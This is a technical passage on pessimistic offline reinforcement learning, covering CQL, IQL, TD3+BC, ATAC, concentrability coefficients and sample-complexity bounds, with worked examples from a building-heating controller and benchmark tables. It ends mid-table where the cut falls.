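CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that the target policy takes more often than the behavior policy, and raises the value of those it takes less often. Suppose the behavior policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the target policy takes each half the time. The ratios of target to behavior probability are 0.56 and 5, so CQL raises the first action's value by 0.44α and lowers the second's by 4α. The state's value under the target policy therefore falls by 0.5 × 4α − 0.5 × 0.44α = 1.78α. Its value under the behavior policy doesn't change, because 0.9 × 0.44α equals 0.1 × 4α apart from rounding.

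The average fall under the target policy can never be negative. Writing D(s) for the fall divided by α,

D(s) = Σ over a of π(a | s) [ π(a | s)/μ(a | s) − 1 ] = Σ over a of [ π(a | s) − μ(a | s) ]² / μ(a | s)

This reduction is zero only when the two policies agree, and it accumulates over time. If every state were like the example and γ were 0.95, the policy's estimated value would be 35.6α too low.

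### What the lower bound covers

For a fixed target policy, Kumar and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ and in every recorded state,

estimated V^π(s) ≤ true V^π(s) − α × (discounted sum of D) + (discounted sum of sampling errors)

Both sums run over the states that the policy later visits. The sampling error in a state is C R_max / ((1 − γ) √N(s)), where N(s) is the number of records from that state and C depends on the noise and on δ. If α is large enough for the penalty to exceed the sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound on the policy's value.

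The bound applies to the average value over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. In the example, the first action's value ends up 0.44α above its Bellman target. CQL could guarantee a lower bound for every action by leaving out the upward push, but each state's value would then fall by a further α, here to 2.78α below the target. On three Hopper datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL underestimated its policies' values by 43, 11 and 7 with the upward push, and by 151, 23 and 157 without it. Average returns were also lower without it, in one case falling from 1,866 to 1,028.

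The theorem requires α to exceed

[ C R_max / (1 − γ) ] × max over s of 1 / ( √N(s) D(s) )

With C = R_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and 100 records per state, the policy in the example requires an α of about 1.1. Because D(s) is in the denominator, a policy closer to the recorded behavior requires a larger α. If the target probabilities were 0.85 and 0.15, D(s) would be 0.028 and the threshold would be 72. A policy that copies the recorded behavior exactly receives no penalty, so no α can guarantee that sampling error has not inflated its estimated value.

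The proof also assumes that every action appears at least once in the log for every recorded state. If setting 9 never occurs in the log but the target policy sometimes uses it, the loss keeps falling as the value of setting 9 falls, so a table of values has no finite solution. Kumar and colleagues suggest confining the values to a fixed range if they might otherwise diverge.

A further theorem links CQL to safe policy improvement. It says that the best policy under CQL's values maximizes the return in the estimated model minus α/(1 − γ) times the average of D(s). Lowering the values therefore amounts to a charge for departing from the log. With high probability, this policy's loss relative to the behavior policy, as estimated from the log, is at most

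2 [ C_r/(1 − γ) + γ R_max C_T/(1 − γ)² ] × E[ √( |A| (D(s) + 1) / N(s) ) ] − predicted improvement

where |A| is the number of actions. Suppose the constants and R_max are again 1, γ is 0.95, D(s) is 1, and each state has four actions and 10,000 records. The first term is then 22.6, while returns can only range from −20 to 20. Reducing it to 1 would take about 5 million records per state, so this guarantee is as hard to use as SPIBB's.

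### The version people run

So far the target policy has been fixed. A learner changes its policy all the time, and recomputing the full penalty for each new policy would be slow. Kumar and colleagues instead push down on whichever distribution of actions has the highest estimated value, plus a bonus for spreading its choices. The best such distribution gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), known as a softmax, and the first part of the loss becomes

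α E[ log Σ over a of exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The first term inside the brackets, the log-sum-exp, behaves like a smooth maximum. In the four-action state, the softmax puts 95% of the downward push on C, which accounts for only 3 of the 94 records. If we treat the four estimates as fixed Bellman targets and set α to 1, the loss is smallest when A and B are each valued at about 1.26, C at 0.45 and D at −1.40. B is slightly ahead of A and now has the highest value, instead of C, whose high estimate came from three lucky records.

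C still ranks highest when α is below about 0.4, and B ranks highest when α is between about 0.4 and 1.06. Above 1.06, A ranks highest because a strong penalty orders actions by how common they are.

This penalty depends on how frequent an action is relative to the others, so the size of the log doesn't affect it. If every count in the example is multiplied by 1,000, C's average of 5.0 is based on 3,000 records, and C is very probably the best action. CQL with α = 1 still gives it a value of 0.45, while a count penalty with κ = 10 now reduces its value only to 4.82. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for the lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, so in principle the user should reduce it. They also describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of records, so that it shrinks automatically.

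If the policy is changing, the lower bound also requires it to stay close to the softmax of the current values. If the softmax probabilities were 0.5 and 0.5 in the two-action example, the policy's probability for either action could differ from 0.5 by at most 0.36. The program therefore trains its policy more slowly than its values, with a learning rate of 0.00003 for the policy and 0.0003 for the values.

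### Staying with recorded actions

Other methods don't change the value estimates but keep the policy near the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a second network to generate actions like those in the log and lets the policy choose only from the generated actions. A version for discrete actions considers only those that are at least, say, 30% as frequent as the most common one. In the four-action state, this leaves A and B, so the policy picks B. The method depends on how well the second network imitates the behavior policy.

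TD3+BC uses a simpler constraint. In problems with continuous actions, a separate network called the actor outputs the action and learns to maximize the estimated value. TD3+BC adds an imitation penalty to the actor's loss:

−Q(s, π(s)) + weight × (π(s) − recorded action)²

TD3+BC leaves the Bellman target unchanged, as *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) points out. Its successor, ReBRAC, also penalizes the target and uses larger networks. The squared penalty can mislead the actor when the log contains two different good actions for the same situation. If one caretaker always used setting 2 on mild mornings and another used setting 8, the penalty pulls the actor toward 5, which neither of them used. Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026) add in *Conservative Value Priors* that methods of this kind are sensitive to poor-quality data.

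Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action. It fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions with a squared loss, weighting each error by τ if the Q-value lies above V(s) and by 1 − τ otherwise. V(s) is the ordinary average of these Q-values at τ = 0.5 and approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1. IQL then trains the Q-values toward r + γV(s′). Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(η [Q(s, a) − V(s)]), usually up to a cap.

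In the four-action state, the average value is 1.20, and IQL with τ = 0.9 gives 1.98, far below C's 5.0. But with η = 1 and no cap in effect, the three records of C get 62% of the weight in the imitation step. IQL avoids making up values for untried actions, but it gives little protection against actions that look good by luck after only a few tries.

Restricting the policy can also leave the value estimates wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with a policy-constraint method called BEAR on expert data from Hopper. BEAR assigned a higher value to the best of several random actions than to the recorded one, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. The recorded actions kept the higher values under CQL. Kumar (2023) argues in the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets* that conservative values remove the need to confine the policy to recorded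 actions, and so allow larger improvements.

### Benchmark results from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, CQL scored far higher than earlier methods on several hard datasets. The table gives D4RL scores from the original paper, averaged over four training runs. It compares CQL with the offline methods BEAR and two versions of BRAC, and with SAC, an online algorithm run unchanged on the logged data.

| Task and data | Imitation | Best earlier offline method | CQL |
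|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Two-legged walker, half-trained policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Two-legged walker, random and expert data mixed | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 8.1 | 37.5 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen, demonstrations and imitated data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

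The largest gains came on mixed data, where copying the average behavior works badly. Kumar and colleagues wrote that only CQL outperformed imitation on the robotic-hand tasks, but the last row contradicts this. On the Atari game Q*bert, using 1% of the data from another program's training, CQL scored 14,012 and the best competing method scored 384.

Researchers still report these scores alongside new ones, although D4RL has since revised its datasets. CQL's 2020 score for a simulated running robot, on a mixture of data from half-trained and expert policies, was 62.4. For the revised data, Valdettaro and colleagues report 75.6 and *UNIQ* reports 95.6. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight CQL scores for locomotion, five of which are identical to the 2020 scores. A new method's lead over CQL can therefore depend on which table its developers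 copied CQL's scores from.

Jackson and colleagues avoided the problem by running every algorithm themselves, allowing each the same number of test episodes for choosing its settings. ReBRAC led on five of the nine datasets for at least some numbers of test episodes and IQL on four, and no algorithm did well on all nine. They also built a program that combines components of many offline methods, but left out CQL because its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity." But in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained policies on several related tasks at once with default settings, CQL generally matched IQL, and TD3+BC did worse than both.

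D4RL no longer separates the best methods. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) calls it saturated as of 2024 and uses OGBench, a harder set of tasks. Many of the leading methods on OGBench use flow networks, which turn random noise into an action step by step and can represent two distinct behaviors without averaging them. On four tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes, *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports IQL scores of 27, 1, 0 and 0. The best scores on those tasks were 97, 84, 93 and 30, although the paper measured its own method at its best point in training. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes CQL and TD3+BC in its D4RL comparison but omits both from its OGBench comparison.

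*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps CQL's conservative loss but computes the Bellman target from several recorded steps instead of one. This draws the estimates toward the behavior policy's values and makes them less pessimistic.

### Starting from a low expectation

Valdettaro and colleagues derive caution from Bayesian inference. Their method starts with a prior belief that every action has a low value, then raises that estimate where the logged data support a higher one. The policy maximizes expected value under the updated belief, without a worst-case estimate or an explicit penalty for uncertainty.

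Each record links two unknown values, since the reward should equal Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, π(s′)) plus a little noise. Suppose the environment is deterministic and we follow a policy through the log. The records determine every value along the path if it reaches the end of an episode or returns to a state-action pair it has already visited. If the path instead reaches a pair that is not in the log, the records determine only how the values along it relate to each other. Valdettaro and colleagues call the pairs in the first case supported. They proved that, for a low enough prior mean and a large enough prior variance, every supported pair gets a higher value than every unsupported one. A large enough prior variance also brings the values of supported pairs as close to the truth as desired.

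For neural networks, the method reduces to one extra term in the loss:

ordinary Q-learning loss + α E[ (Q(s, a) − m)² ]

Here m is the prior mean, and the actions in the extra term come from the current policy. This term pulls a value toward m, whereas CQL pushes on it with no target level. If the prior in the four-action state counts as 20 records with a value of zero, A, B and C get values of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.65, so B ranks first.

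A prior mean of zero would be too high for the heating controller, whose rewards are all negative. The paper's general remedy is to subtract the smallest recorded reward from every reward, so that zero becomes a low value. The user can also set m to the return of a harmless default behavior, such as a robot standing still.

Averaged over 15 locomotion datasets from D4RL, the method scored 76.9, compared with 68.9 for IQL, 67.6 for TD3+BC and 67.3 for CQL. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Valdettaro and colleagues chose its settings for each task by testing policies in the real simulator and took the other scores from an earlier paper. Their proofs cover only deterministic problems small enough to store their values in a table, and they found no obvious default for α. On the running robot, weakening the prior improved the score until training became unstable, while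 making the prior too strong gradually lowered the score.

### Setting the penalty in practice

Kumar and colleagues also tried adjusting α automatically. The user sets a limit on the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average value of the recorded actions, and α rises whenever the gap exceeds that limit. This helped greatly in the mazes, where success on one dataset was 53%, compared with 21% for a fixed α of 5. But the results are sensitive to the limit. With a limit of 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the estimated values fell to about −1 million. With a limit of 10, the values for some human demonstrations rose above 1 million, while a limit of 5 kept them below the true values.

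The researchers could see these failures in the predicted values without deploying a policy. This check catches absurd estimates, but it cannot show which of two plausible settings gives the better policy. For Atari, they set α by hand to 4 with 1% of the data, 1 with 10% and 0.5 with 20%. Hand-set values remain common. For example, *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a descendant of CQL meant for later online training, and sets α to 1 for the robotic hand and 5 for everything else.

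The program also departs from the mathematics when actions are continuous. It can't sum exp Q(s, a) over infinitely many actions, so it estimates the sum from ten random actions and ten from the current policy, weighted to correct for how likely each was to be drawn. For a robotic hand with 24 joints, these weights vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable. A variant that avoids the weights raised the score from 37.5 to 55.8 on the human pen demonstrations but lowered it from 61.2 to 4.6 in a medium-sized maze.

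Kumar and colleagues proved their lower bound for tables, linear models and a restricted class of neural networks, and left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. As evidence that the bound holds for the networks they used, they ran the trained policies in the simulator and compared the returns with the predictions, on three datasets for a single robot. They had no validation error to use in deciding when to stop training, so they ran every D4RL experiment for a million steps.

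## What the data must cover: the theory of pessimism

A pessimistic method avoids actions that the log does not support, so it can find a good policy only if the log supports one. Theorists have worked out how much support is enough, and their answers depend on how they measure coverage.

### A number for coverage

Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted:

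d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ over t of γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Let μ(s, a) be the share of that pair in the distribution that produced the log. The concentrability coefficient of π is the largest ratio between the two:

C^π = max over s, a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Suppose a new heating controller would spend 2% of its time using setting 5 on cold mornings, and that combination makes up 0.5% of the log. The ratio for this state-action pair is 4, so C^π is at least 4. The coefficient is 1 for the policy that produced the log and infinite for a policy that uses an action the caretaker would never take.

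These are the visit-frequency ratios that some off-policy evaluation methods use, so they need not multiply over time. But if a policy leads to a state that can be reached only by making ten particular choices in a row, and the behavior policy makes each choice half the time, the coefficient is still at least 1,024.

Older theory required a bound on C^π for every policy. In the office building, the caretaker would have had to try every burner setting in every condition that any sequence of settings could cause, including frozen pipes. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require a bound for only one good policy. They call this single-policy concentrability and write C* for the coefficient of an optimal policy.

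### Why one well-covered choice is enough

Suppose a log contains 10,000 pulls of arm A, which has a true mean reward of 0.6, and one pull of arm B, which has a true mean of 0.3 but happened to give a reward of 1. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. A greedy learner picks B and gets 0.3 less per decision, on average, than it would from A. With δ = 0.05 for each arm, Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower bound 0.012 below A's observed average and 1.22 below B's. The lower bounds are about 0.59 and −0.22, so a pessimistic learner picks A.

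More pulls of A would not help the greedy learner. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, with a log of any size above 500 pulls, the greedy choice can earn almost 0.3 less than the best arm on average, even when the best arm accounts for over 90% of the log.

The pessimist's loss has a simple bound. Write b for the amount subtracted from an arm's average. If the bounds hold, then

true mean of the chosen arm ≥ its lower bound ≥ A's lower bound = A's average − b(A) ≥ A's true mean − 2b(A)

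The second step holds because the pessimist picks the arm with the highest lower bound. In the example, the chosen arm's mean is at most 0.024 below A's. This bound relies on three estimates, each of which fails at most 5% of the time, so it holds with probability at least 85%. The bound does not depend on how many times B was pulled.

The same argument gives no guarantee when the best arm is the one with few pulls. If B's true mean were 0.9, the pessimistic rule would still choose A and lose 0.3 in expected reward. With an observed average of 0.9, B would need 16 pulls before its lower bound exceeded A's.

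### The central inequality

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended this reasoning to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm estimates each Bellman update from the log and subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a). The penalty must be an uncertainty quantifier, meaning that with high probability it exceeds the error of the estimated update for every state and action at once.

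Let Q̂ be the resulting value estimate, V̂(s) its maximum over actions, and π̂ the policy that picks the maximizing action. The estimated update is off by at most Γ in either direction, so after the subtraction

0 ≤ r(s, a) + γ E[V̂(s′)] − Q̂(s, a) ≤ 2Γ(s, a)

The left half means that each estimate is at most what one real step followed by V̂ would give. Applying this at every step along π̂'s path shows that V̂ never exceeds π̂'s true value.

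The right half limits how far V̂ can fall below the value of any comparison policy π. Because V̂ is a maximum over actions, it is at least as high as the average of Q̂ over π's choices. The shortfall V^π(s) − V̂(s) is therefore at most the average of 2Γ(s, a) plus γ times the shortfall in the next state. Repeating this along π's path and combining the two halves gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] × average of Γ(s, a) over the pairs that π visits

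where J is the expected return. If the uncertainty is 0.01 wherever π goes and γ = 0.95, the learned policy loses at most 0.4 relative to π. Uncertainty about places π never visits costs nothing. Jin and colleagues proved the inequality for episodes of fixed length, with an optimal policy as π. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved it for discounted returns and any π, with a small extra term because the algorithm stops after finitely many updates.

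A greedy learner is also subject to the optimizer's curse along its own path. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation. Subtracting Γ removes it from the loss and leaves only the uncertainty along the comparison policy's path.

To bring in the concentrability coefficient, suppose Γ(s, a) = V_max √(L/N(s, a)), where L is a logarithmic factor. A log of N transitions contains about N μ(s, a) records of each pair, which is at least N d^π(s, a)/C^π. If π is deterministic it visits at most |S| pairs, and averaging Γ over them gives

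J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [2 V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( L |S| C^π / N )

With 50 states, C^π = 4, γ = 0.95, L = 1 and returns between 0 and 20, reducing this bound to 1 takes 128 million transitions. Rashidinejad and colleagues' theorem has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) inside the root because their algorithm splits the logged data into separate parts for successive updates. They also proved a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. For C* well above 1, it leaves open whether a better method could reduce the data needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 at γ = 0.95.

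Jin and colleagues also treated linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. With φ(s, a) for the feature vector and Λ for the sum of φφᵀ over the log plus the identity matrix, the penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

The penalty is small where the log contains many records with similar features, so even a state that never occurs in the log can have a low penalty. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the formula becomes β/√(N(s, a) + 1), which is nearly the count penalty of the previous section. The theorem assumes nothing about coverage, so it still holds for a poor log, but the bound is then large. It also holds if the caretaker changed habits while recording the log.

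### From expert logs to varied ones

An operator often does not know how much of their log comes from an expert, so they cannot tell whether imitation would be enough. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' framework, C* = 1 means that an optimal policy produced the log, and larger values mean that more of the data come from other policies.

For a single decision in one of several states, they proved that the pessimist's expected loss is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

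√( |S| (C* − 1) / N ) + |S| / N

No algorithm can do substantially better, and the pessimistic algorithm does not need C* as an input. With 50 states and 100,000 records, the formula gives 0.0005 for C* = 1, 0.023 for C* = 2 and 0.068 for C* = 10. The loss on expert data shrinks as 1/N because the expert's action has far more records than any other, and so a far smaller penalty. The algorithm therefore picks that action even if another has a higher average. The remaining loss comes from states where the log has no record of the expert's action.

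Copying the most common action in each state is not a safe substitute. For any C* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues built a problem where a worse action is the most common one in some states, so this rule loses at least C* − 1 however large the log grows.

With only one state, the result is less favorable to pessimism. If the best arm accounts for more than half the pulls, the loss from choosing the most-pulled arm shrinks exponentially with N. A pessimistic algorithm could match that rate only with a very large penalty, which would make it perform badly when the best arm is rarer. The paper proves that no single penalty setting is optimal in both cases.

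For sequences of decisions, the proofs that pessimism is optimal cover logs that come almost entirely from an expert and logs with C* clearly above 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that pessimism is also optimal for logs between these two cases, and confirmed this for one problem with three steps.

### Keeping value functions consistent

A separate penalty for every state-action pair is hard to calculate for a general class of value functions, and it can be more pessimistic than the data justify. Suppose a starting state leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the data show that one room is worth 10 and the other 0, but not which is which. The lowest possible value for each room is 0, so a method that takes a lower bound for each state separately values the start at 0, even though it is worth 5 in either case.

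Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply pessimism only to the starting state. For each policy π, their algorithm collects all the value functions f whose Bellman error on the log is at most ε. It judges π by the lowest starting value among them and returns the policy with the highest such value:

max over π of min over consistent f of f(s₀, π)

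In the example, both consistent functions give 5, so the policy gets 5.

The squared difference between f(s, a) and r + γf(s′, π) reflects both the Bellman error of f and noise from the random next state. To correct for this noise, the algorithm subtracts the smallest squared difference that any function in the class can achieve against the same targets.

The method makes two assumptions about its class of functions. Realizability means that the class contains a good approximation to the Q-values of every policy under consideration. Completeness means that applying a Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function that is at least approximately in the class. Adding functions to the class can break completeness but not realizability, so a larger neural network is not automatically safer.

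Under these assumptions, the loss against a policy π is at most of order

[V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( C log(|F| |Π| / δ) / n )

where n is the number of transitions and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. The number of states does not appear. C is a milder coefficient than C^π: it measures how much larger the Bellman errors of functions in the class can be on π's path than in the data. States that look different to an engineer do no harm if no function in the class treats them differently. Against the behavior policy C is 1, so the theorem also limits how far the learned policy can fall below it.

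The constants in the paper's formula for the threshold are large. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and only 24 million combinations of value function and policy, the formula gives ε ≈ 1.1 million/n. With n = 1 million transitions, the algorithm would accept value functions whose typical error per step is about as large as the largest possible reward.

Searching through all policies is also impractical. Xie and colleagues give a version that adds the Bellman error as a penalty and improves the policy gradually. Its error shrinks only as n^(−1/5) in general, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. Bellman-consistent pessimism is still in use, for example as the underlying algorithm of *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from preferences.

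### Maximizing the worst-case gain

Petrik and colleagues' example of two policies in the same uncertain state showed that a policy with the highest guaranteed return does not necessarily have the highest guaranteed improvement. Cheng, Xie and colleagues apply that point to learned value functions in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method, ATAC, trains a policy (the actor) against a critic, a value function chosen to fit the data while making the actor look worse than the behavior policy. They call this relative pessimism.

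Writing μ also for the behavior policy, the critic picks the f that minimizes

E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + β × (Bellman error of f)

where s and a come from the log and f(s, π) is the average of f over the actor's choices. The actor then maximizes the first term. A standard identity says that, with the true Q-values in place of f, this term equals (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)), the real improvement on a reduced scale.

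The true Q-values have no Bellman error, so if they are among the critic's options, the critic's minimum is never higher than the real improvement. If the actor copies the behavior policy, the first term is zero for every f, so the actor can always achieve a minimum of at least zero. The policy it chooses therefore performs at least as well as the behavior policy.

This holds for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0 the critic ignores the rewards, and ATAC becomes a form of imitation. A method that maximizes the guaranteed return itself has no such fallback, and at β = 0 its critic would give every policy the lowest value it could. With a finite log, the permitted loss against the behavior policy is of order

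[V_max / (1 − γ)] √(D/N) + β V_max² D / ((1 − γ) N)

plus an optimization error, where D measures the complexity of the two function classes. The guarantee therefore survives as long as β grows more slowly than N. Competing with the best covered policy requires a specific β, proportional to N^(2/3), and also completeness.

The guarantee against the behavior policy has three main assumptions:

- The critic's class contains the true Q-values of every policy the actor might use.
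- The actor's class contains the behavior policy.
- The optimizer has vanishing regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed policy goes to zero over the training rounds.

The neural-network version uses a standard optimizer with no such guarantee. On one Hopper dataset, it still beat the behavior policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. The results on human data were very different. For this table of D4RL scores, Cheng and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator.

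| Task and data | Behavior policy | Imitation | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 44.2 | 29.0 | 85.6 |
| Two-legged walker, earlier training data | 14.8 | 11.3 | 92.5 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 34.4 | 53.1 |
| Robotic hand moving a ball, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

ATAC and every other method in the comparison performed worse than the behavior policy on all eight datasets that contained human demonstrations, alone or mixed with data generated by imitating them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the second assumption failed. People may act on what they remember, and a policy that sees only the current state cannot reproduce that. A caretaker who turns the boiler down because of yesterday's complaint would cause the same problem. The guarantee may therefore not apply to logs of human decisions, where a guarantee against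 performing worse than people matters most.

### When good coverage is not enough

Completeness is a strong assumption, and researchers long wondered whether good coverage could replace it. Wang, Foster and Kakade showed in 2020 that one common form of coverage, in which the data extend in every direction of the feature space, cannot replace completeness for linear value functions. The amount of data required can still grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

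A small example shows how errors can grow so fast. Suppose there are four features, and each recorded state has exactly one of them at full strength. The data then cover every feature but no state that mixes them. The estimated value of a state with all four features at half strength is half the sum of the four estimated weights, so if each weight is too high by 0.01, the value is too high by 0.02. If every recorded state leads to such a mixed state, the error doubles at each step and exceeds 10 after ten steps.

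Requiring a finite concentrability coefficient rules this case out, because a policy that visits the mixed states would have an infinite coefficient. But Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that even a small coefficient for every policy is not enough. Their problems have two actions, a coefficient of at most 16 and two candidate value functions, which between them include the Q-values of every policy. Unless the number of samples is at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states, any algorithm loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return on some problem in the family. Because this requirement grows with the number of states, no finite log would be enough for continuous states.

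The difficulty comes from what the paper calls over-coverage, which means that the data include states no policy can reach. This can happen when engineers start a simulator in arbitrary conditions. Records from these states make different environments look alike, and the learner cannot tell which states matter. A learner that could run new experiments from the recorded states would not have this problem.

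A second theorem covers data that real policies produced. The required number of samples is then at least proportional to the smallest of roughly |S|^(1/3), 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is the limit on the coefficient. At γ = 0.95, 2^(1/(1−γ)) is about a million. But 2^(C/32) is only 4 when C is 64, so this result is a serious obstacle only when coverage is much poorer than that.

### What whole episodes add

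These lower bounds apply to logs of separate transitions. A heating log usually records entire days in order, and Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, showed that this order can make a problem solvable when it would be impossible with separate transitions. They assume that every policy's Q-values are linear in d known features and that the data cover every policy with a coefficient of at most C₀.

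Even when Q-values are linear in the features, the linear function class can fail to be Bellman complete in states where the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately, and another earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth 0.5. Both are worth 1, so they can have identical features. No function of those features can then represent their different immediate rewards, so a Bellman update can produce a function outside the class.

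The remedy is to skip states where the choice of action matters little. When a recorded episode reaches one, the learner accepts the logged action, adds up the rewards, and continues to the next state where the choice matters. This requires a log that keeps each episode's steps in order. If the learner skips only states where the actions' values differ by at most α, the loss over H steps is at most Hα.

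Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, tightened the analysis. To find a policy within ε of the best, the number of episodes required is, apart from constants and logarithms,

C₀³ H⁷ d³ / ε²

Evaluating a given policy takes C₀⁵ H⁷ d³ / ε² episodes, and the analyst must also know the behavior policy's action probabilities. With H = 10 steps per episode, d = 5 features, C₀ = 2 and an error of ε = 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the previous formula gives 10 billion episodes and this one gives 40 billion. The results are still an advance because neither count depends on the number of states, and both grow polynomially rather than exponentially with episode length.

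The learner does not know which states to skip, so it considers many possibilities and keeps the value function with the highest starting value. This optimistic choice works only because the data cover every policy, which makes all the candidates accurate. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute the answer. They also list related problems that remain hard even when the data contain whole episodes. If only the evaluated policy's Q-values are in the class, evaluation can still take exponentially many episodes. A 2026 result shows that learning is also infeasible in general if only the optimal policy's Q-values are in the class.

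### Whether pessimism is the best strategy

Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as minimax optimal, which usually means that no method has a substantially smaller worst-case loss. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) argues that this does not distinguish pessimism from other approaches. It studies bandits with a fixed number of pulls per arm and rules that adjust each arm's average up or down according to its uncertainty. Many of these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, including greedy and even optimistic ones.

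The two-armed example shows why. Suppose B's reward is either 0 or 1, with a true mean of either 0.3 or 0.9. The pessimist chooses A whatever the reward from B's single pull, so it loses 0.3 if B is the better arm and nothing otherwise. The greedy learner chooses B only if the pull gave 1, so it loses 0.09 on average if B's mean is 0.3 and 0.03 if it is 0.9. The greedy learner therefore has a smaller worst-case average loss than the pessimist.

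The results in favor of pessimism use other standards. Jin and colleagues' lower bound divides the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, so missing the best arm counts heavily if that arm is common in the log and little if it is rare. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm is reasonably common in the log. Both standards make sense if the people who produced the log were competent, but not if they systematically avoided the best action.

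The argument for pessimism is more direct when the goal is safe improvement. The log always covers the behavior policy, so pessimism limits the loss relative to that policy. In the example, the behavior policy earns almost exactly 0.6. The pessimistic learner matches it in both cases, while the greedy learner risks dropping to 0.3 for a chance of reaching 0.9. An operator whose tenants will tolerate no deterioration has reason to choose pessimism despite its worse minimax score.

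### Why an operator cannot check coverage

The concentrability coefficient depends on how often a new policy would visit each state in the real building. The operator would have to estimate those frequencies from the log, and the estimates are least reliable where coverage is poor. To compute C*, the operator would also have to know the optimal policy.

Suppose the caretaker used setting 7 on five cold mornings, and the rooms warmed normally each time. If setting 7 trips the boiler 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that five records contain no failure. A policy that always uses setting 7 would then look well covered, even though the log contains nothing about how to run the building after a failure.

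Xie and colleagues call concentrability assumptions "unverifiable" and contrast them with a condition that an analyst can check from the log alone in linear problems, namely that the recorded features extend in every direction. But this condition is sufficient only together with realizability and completeness, which the analyst cannot confirm from the log. Wang, Foster and Kakade show what can happen without completeness.

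The operator can calculate the learned policy's pessimistic value V̂ without knowing C^π. When the penalties are valid, V̂ is a lower bound on the policy's true value. If V̂ is above the baseline's performance, poor coverage elsewhere does not matter. If it is below, the operator cannot tell from V̂ alone whether the policy is bad or the log has too little data to show that it is good.

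## What caution costs in performance

An operator who rejects every policy whose lower bound is below the baseline's performance will sometimes reject a real improvement, and pessimistic training can miss improvements in the same way. The argument that limited the pessimist's loss with two arms also applies to whole policies. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) shows that the loss relative to the best policy is at most the amount by which the algorithm underestimates that policy. Once every estimate is a lower bound, lowering the estimates further only weakens this guarantee.

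### Rejected actions, distorted rankings and copying

Suppose the heating system's log covers three burner settings. The operator measures value in euros saved per cold morning and subtracts κ/√N from each estimate, where N is the number of records.

| Setting | Records | True value | Estimate, κ = 0 | κ = 4 | κ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
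| 9 | 1 | −3.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |

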